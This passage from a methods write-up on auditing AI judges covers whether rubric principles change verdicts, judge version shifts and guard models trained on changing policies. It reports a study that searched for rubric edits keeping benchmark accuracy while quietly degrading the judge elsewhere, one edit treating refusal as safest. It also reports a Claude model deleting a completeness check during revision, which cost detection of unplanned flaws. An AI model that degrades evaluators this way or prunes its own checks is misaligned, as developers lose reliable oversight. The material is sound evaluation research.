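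Thresholds set after seeing the results can favour the conclusion the researcher expects. *Version Shift* acknowledges that it formalised its thresholds after some of the data existed. It then applied them unchanged to two later changes of judge, which is a reasonable remedy. Stopping early can also mislead. One of the paper's comparisons looked significant with nine cases, but the effect disappeared at the planned sample size.

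### What a report has to disclose

Several publications list what users of AI judges should report. *LLJ Cards* (2026) lists the model's family, version and size, the date of access, the sampling settings, the final prompt, and how the researchers turned the output into a score. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) adds flip rates, rules for ties, and checks before and after a change of model version. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends at least five runs per judge and an interval for the flip rate. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) starts its list with whether the model evaluated other models' outputs or annotated other text.

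A test of a principle also needs δ, r and the evidence behind them. The right-hand column below lists what a reader cannot rule out if a report omits each item.

| What the report should give | What a reader cannot rule out without it |
|---|---|
| The judge's version, date of access, settings and full prompts, with and without the principle | Another difference between the prompts, or a change of model, caused the result |
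| The rule for reading verdicts, and the number of unreadable answers | The script recorded a fixed verdict for answers it couldn't read |
| The source and number of cases, how many the researcher built, and how many separate questions they came from | The result depends on an unusual mix of cases, or the intervals are too narrow |
| Who labelled the required verdicts, whether they saw the judge's verdicts, and how many cases they marked "does not apply" or "unclear" | The labels copy the judge's default, or the principle applied to few cases |
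| The judge's default on each case, with the number of runs, both orders, and the cases without a stable default | The apparently divergent cases are close calls |
| Jitter, measured separately for each prompt | Random variation caused the flips |
| δ as a count and an interval | The principle was almost never at stake |
| r as a count and an interval, separately for ordinary and built cases | The judge neglects the principle, or would follow it if it were at stake |
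| Verdicts that moved in each direction | Some verdicts moved away from what the principle requires |
| The flip rate after a paraphrase, and the margin for equivalence | The judge reacted to the wording |
| The result of a positive control | The judge was too weak, or the principle never reached it |
| The thresholds, when the researcher fixed them, and every test run, including failures | The researcher chose the lines or the tests after seeing the results |

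Many answers can be unreadable. In an early stage of *Pinned and Still Unstable*, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers did not give the verdict in a form the script could read. The researcher then switched to an output format that the provider's software enforces.

Readers can use the same list to judge published claims. Bagaria and colleagues reversed health criteria and found flip rates of 16.8% and 32.2%. Treating each response as a separate case, the intervals are 14.6% to 19.2% and 29.4% to 35.2%, so the sample was large enough. Redundancy is an unlikely explanation because the criteria were reversed. But the researchers did not report jitter, and the judge did poorly on the positive control, so the conclusion under the decision table is "cannot tell".

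## Acting on the diagnosis and repeating the test

After the audit, the developer has to decide whether to keep F, which is redundant, and how to get the judge to apply N, which it mostly neglects.

### The case for deleting F

If the developer deleted F, about 13 verdicts in 1,000 would switch back to favoring the response with more factual errors, a change few tests would detect. Removing one line from a prompt saves almost nothing, but removing dozens saves more. Extra principles can also interfere with the judge's verdicts on the other principles.

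*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares judges' verdicts when they check each criterion in a separate request with their verdicts when they check all the criteria in one request. On HealthBench, the medical conversations that Bagaria and colleagues also used, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of responses. Random variation between runs can't explain this, because the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time on repeated runs.

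These were small open-weight models, and the problem may be minor for stronger ones. Asgari and colleagues gave a Claude judge the same check inside shorter and longer lists. Between 2.1% and 3.5% of its answers changed, about as many as when they reran an identical list (0% to 3.2%). A developer can also avoid the problem by testing one principle per request, though this takes more requests.

Extra criteria do the most harm when a response must pass all of them. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good responses, and do so independently, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of good responses pass. When Asgari and colleagues increased the number of general checks a judge used to test whether responses kept to their sources from three to ten, the share of faithful responses that passed fell from 77.5% to 41.2%, while the share of unfaithful ones caught rose only from 92.5% to 95.0%. According to *From Holistic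 Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based judging, detailed rubrics help on reasoning tasks but hurt on coding tasks when they include irrelevant criteria.

### The case for keeping F

F is redundant for one judge on one set of cases, and that set may lack a rare kind of case. Asgari and colleagues give an example from their security reports. One check asked, "does the report mention every other real weakness in the inventory?" Claude Opus 5.5, revising the rubric without labelled examples, deleted it in nearly every test environment and in one note called it "the vague completeness check". Without the check, the judge still caught all 60 planted flaws it had caught before. But it had also caught all 12 reports that omitted a weakness nobody had planned for, and now it caught only three of them in one run and one in another. A researcher who tested the rubric only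 on the planted flaws would have called the check redundant.

The researchers then tried a rule against deleting any check that was the only one to catch some flawed report. The rule didn't protect this check, because each environment had only one report of the relevant kind and the rule could not use a report's own label to decide that report's verdict. They recommend having at least two labelled examples of each rare flaw and banning automatic edits to checks that came from people or from human labels.

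F is useful as insurance because the judge follows it on 85% of the built divergent pairs. N offers much less protection, since the judge would keep its default on about 70% of the cases where N disagreed with that default. A developer should therefore usually keep a redundant principle that the judge follows, unless the list is long or another principle serves the same purpose. A redundant principle that the judge neglects shouldn't count as a safeguard.

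### What changes when the judge changes

Companies replace models often, and a new judge may have different defaults. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* kept the rubric and the research proposals fixed and replaced only the judge. Such a replacement can change the overall severity of the scores, the ranking of the proposals, and the judge's ability to tell them apart.

| Change of judge | Average score on ordinary proposals | Share of the top 30% that changed | Increase over two runs of one version |
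|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, but the interval includes zero | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The last column matters because two runs of the same judge also select somewhat different proposals. Most of Mistral's change was this noise, since its old version was already unstable, but nearly all of Gemma's change came from the new version. Gemma's average hardly moved, so a developer who compared only averages would have missed the change.

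Mistral 3.2 had a different fault. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific explanation for each and could list their defects. A researcher testing a principle with this judge would see almost no scores change and might diagnose neglect, but a positive control would reveal the fault. The fault depended on the task and the prompt. The same model still distinguished good from bad in code reviews, and paraphrasing the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores.

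The study didn't add or remove principles, so its relevance to redundancy is an inference. The inference is fairly direct, however, because δ depends on the judge's defaults. Suppose the new judge has a different default on a share c of the pairs. With two possible verdicts and unchanged labels, the new divergence rate must lie between these limits:

|δ − c| ≤ new δ ≤ δ + c

If 10% of the defaults change, N's divergence rate goes from 4% to between 6% and 14%, and F's goes from 1.5% to between 8.5% and 11.5%. When δ is close to zero, nearly every changed default creates a new divergent case, so a strongly redundant principle is likely to become less redundant. Its responsiveness can change too, because the new judge's defaults may be easier or harder to change.

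Re-measuring δ takes much less work than the original audit because the human labels are still valid. The researcher can run the new judge without the principle on 200 of the labelled ordinary pairs. If eight are divergent, the 95% interval for δ is 2.0% to 7.7%, which is still below the 10% line in the decision table. *Version Shift* proposes a check of similar size, about 200 requests, before a new judge scores anything important.

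Verdicts may vary less from judge to judge when instructions are specific. In Asgari and colleagues' tests, three Claude judges agreed on 97.0% to 98.1% of their answers to individual yes-or-no checks. When the same models rated reports on a general five-point scale and only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. All three models come from one company, so judges from different companies may agree less on the checks.

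### Edits that pass the benchmark and fail elsewhere

A principle can also affect the same judge differently on different sets of cases. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, call one form of this *Rubric-Induced Preference Drift*. A developer edits a rubric, checks that the judge's accuracy on a benchmark hasn't fallen, and then uses the judge on a different kind of case, where the edit has made it worse.

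They paired benchmark datasets with target datasets, all containing human preferences, and measured accuracy as how often the judge agreed with people. They had a language model rewrite the original rubric many times and considered only the versions that kept their accuracy on a held-out part of the benchmark. They then selected the one that lowered accuracy on the target most. For comparison, they also edited the rubric to improve benchmark accuracy alone. The table shows the accuracy of their main judge, Qwen3-14B, on cases not used in the editing.

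| Benchmark and target | Benchmark: original rubric | Benchmark: harmful edits | Target: original rubric | Target: benchmark-only edits | Target: harmful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, RMB (harmlessness) | 68.6% | 70.6% | 82.6% | 85.0% | 54.7% |
| Anthropic, SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 67.4% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 65.1% | 62.7% |
| Ultra, Real (helpfulness) | 72.8% | 73.2% | 61.9% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
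| Ultra, Creative (helpfulness) | 72.8% | 72.1% | 59.1% | 58.2% | 54.5% |

The largest loss, 27.9 percentage points, took the judge's accuracy from 82.6% to little better than chance, but it came from a deliberate search for harmful edits. Ordinary edits, made for the benchmark alone, did far less damage, lowering target accuracy by 0.9 to 4.7 points on three pairs and raising it by 2.4 on the fourth. *When Rubrics Backfire*, an abstract about the same effect, gives the 27.9% figure without mentioning the search, so a reader could mistake it for the normal risk of editing a rubric.

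The harmful edits were hard to notice. In blind comparisons, human and AI evaluators preferred the edited rubrics to the originals. One edited rubric favoured shorter answers and another treated refusing to engage as the safest response. Both preferences sound reasonable, and the benchmark probably contained few cases where they led to the wrong choice. In the terms used here, the old and new rubrics mostly required the same verdicts on the benchmark but different ones on the target. (The study reports accuracy, not changed verdicts, so some changes on the benchmark may also have cancelled out.)

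Checking the edits on a second benchmark reduced the loss on Ultra-Real from 9.5 points to 4.3 but made no difference on the pair with the largest loss. A majority vote of three judges recovered at most 3.7 points on any pair.

Asgari and colleagues saw a similar failure without searching for harmful edits. A revision by Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed no verdict on the 36 reports they used to approve revisions, but on reports from other environments it cut the share of correct reports that passed from 95.8% to 70.8%. A low flip rate on one set of cases is therefore weak evidence of a low flip rate on another, even when the judge and the edit are the same. The developer needs a sample of the cases the judge will grade, and a new sample whenever those cases change.

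### Getting a judge to apply N

Rewording the instruction more forcefully is the easiest remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Telling GPT-4o to ignore its outside knowledge closed less than a third of its accuracy gap in Lee and colleagues' study, and stricter prompts didn't reliably help the judges Uyar tested. Fuller instructions did help GPT-5.6 Terra in *Cherry-pick Override*, but they added definitions and examples, so emphasis alone may not explain the gain.

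Another option is to ask the judge only which response leaves the decision to the user, and let a script choose the response from its answer. In the audit, the judge could answer this question correctly on 252 of the 280 pairs where N had failed to change its verdict. If it also answers correctly on the other 120 pairs, responsiveness rises from 30% to 93% (372 of 400). The judge would also need to be asked whether each response gives the facts, because N requires both. The script would ignore everything else about the responses, so this works best for principles that come down to a few factual questions.

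The developer could also train the judge. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* describes a method that teaches a judge to give the same verdicts on a whole list of criteria as it gives on each one separately. On a set of scientific questions, the share of responses with fully matching verdicts rose from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B. This makes the judge more consistent but doesn't fix neglect, because the training targets are the judge's own verdicts. A judge that neglects N when it stands alone would learn to neglect it in a list too.

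### Training on policies that change

*Guard models* are judges that check conversations or the actions of AI agents for violations, and many of them use a fixed list of harms. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained guard models to apply whatever policy the developer supplies. They built 40,000 policies from a bank of about 5,000 rules, such as a ban on discounts, and had language models write a dialogue for each policy. They then trained on these dialogues and on ordinary safety data. To test what the policies contributed, they separately trained copies of Qwen3-4B on different data. Before this training, the model's F1 score on their test set, DynaBench, was 26.7%. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real violations with the share of violations the model flags. The score rose to 33.3% after training on safety data alone and to 75.4% after training on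 the varied policies alone.

In this design each dialogue is paired with its own policy, so a model might still learn shortcuts. For instance, some dialogues show a user trying to talk the agent into breaking a rule, and a model could learn to treat a pushy user as a sign of a violation without reading the rule.

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using *policy counterfactuals*, which keep an agent's recorded actions fixed and change the policy. Suppose an agent emails a customer's file to an outside accountant who is under contract. One policy forbids sending files outside the company, and the other allows it for accountants under contract. A model that relies on its default gives the same verdict both times and is wrong once. Without using the policy, the best it can do is give each verdict a probability of one half.

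Their training data blocks two other shortcuts. *Behavioural counterfactuals* keep the policy and change what the agent did, so a model can't learn that strict-sounding policies always mean a violation. Other examples reorder or relabel the rules without changing their meaning, which teaches the model to ignore those differences.

Feng and colleagues tested several models on 1,000 cases of their own and on the 543 cases in DynaBench. About half the cases in each set are violations, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%.

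| Model | Accuracy on AdaGuard's test set | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, AdaGuard's starting point | 58.9% | 51.9% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2, without special training | 76.1% | 83.1% |

DynaGuard and AdaGuard each did best on their own developers' test set, so some of what they learned may be specific to that data. The smallest AdaGuard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 82.6% on its own test set and 51.4% on DynaBench. GPT-5.2 beat both trained models on DynaBench, which suggests that this kind of training matters most for small, cheap judges.

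### Do these tests contain enough divergent cases?

Qwen3Guard's verdicts are the closest thing to default verdicts in these results, because it received the policies but kept its own fixed safety categories. If its verdicts were AdaGuard-8B's defaults, δ would be 41.1% on AdaGuard's test set, and net responsiveness would be (89.5 − 58.9) ÷ 41.1, or about 74%. On DynaBench, net responsiveness would be about 52%. Both test sets would then contain hundreds of divergent cases.

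Most of those cases may be easy, however. Qwen3Guard flagged only six of the 267 violations in DynaBench, probably because its harm categories don't cover things like a broken rule about discounts. A guard model with no default on discounts is like a judge with no default on cats and dogs, and following a policy there doesn't show that it would give up a strong default. The estimate also comes from comparing two different models, since Feng and colleagues didn't run AdaGuard without a policy.

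They also don't report how many of the 1,000 test cases are policy counterfactuals. This matters because a judge that ignores the policy is wrong on exactly half of the cases in opposing pairs but could be right on everything else. It could reach 89.5% accuracy if 21% of the test cases were in such pairs, so only a larger share would prove that AdaGuard-8B used the policies. A better measure would be the share of pairs in which the model gets both verdicts right.

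Two of DynaBench's 16 categories are closer to what a test of neglect needs. In "Ultra Safety" cases, the policy forbids language that usual safety standards allow. In "Anti Safety" cases, it allows things that might count as harmful under those standards, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. If the cases are split equally among the categories, these two contain about 68 in total, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points if r is near 50%. Accuracy on these cases is better evidence of whether a guard model can override its training than accuracy on the whole set.

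### The risk of too much obedience

A developer needs a judge that follows good principles, but such a judge will also follow badly drafted ones. Many of the generated checks in Asgari and colleagues' study asked for things the task didn't require, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Three Claude judges enforced these checks and passed at most 4.2% of the correct reports. With no checks, the same judges passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a finding.

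N has a similar flaw. Suppose a user writes that their father has chest pain and a numb arm, and asks whether to call an ambulance or wait. Response A lists possible causes and leaves the decision to the user, while response B says to call an ambulance now. N requires the judge to choose A. A judge that neglects N would probably choose B, which is what the person who wrote N would want.

Let q be the share of divergent cases on which the principle, as written, requires a verdict its author would reject. Raising responsiveness then changes agreement with the author's intention by:

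δ × (increase in r) × (1 − 2q)

For N, with δ at 4%, training that raised r from 30% to 90% would change 24 more verdicts in 1,000. If q is 10%, about 22 of them would improve and two would get worse. If q is above 50%, training would worsen more verdicts than it improved. Even at 10%, the two worse verdicts may matter more than the 22 better ones, since one could involve a medical emergency.

The researcher can estimate q by asking the principle's author to review the divergent cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. Where the author rejects what the principle requires, the wording needs an exception, such as "unless delay could endanger someone". It is best to add the exception before making the judge more obedient. The wording may also need a rule for conflicts between criteria, because in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* even a frontier reasoning judge left out the trade-off assumptions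 its verdicts depended on.

### What to run again

The work needed for a repeat test depends on what has changed.

| What changed | What the researcher can reuse | What to run or collect again |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | The labelled pairs | Defaults, jitter, the positive control, then δ and r |
| The wording of the principle | The judge's defaults | Labels on pairs the edit could affect, then δ, r and the paraphrase test |
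| Another principle in the same prompt | Labels, and defaults recorded with no principle | Verdicts under the full list, to see whether the change disturbed them |
| The kind of case the judge grades | The built pairs, with new weights | A new ordinary sample with labels and defaults, then δ |

After a change of judge, some of the built pairs may no longer diverge, and counting them would overstate r.
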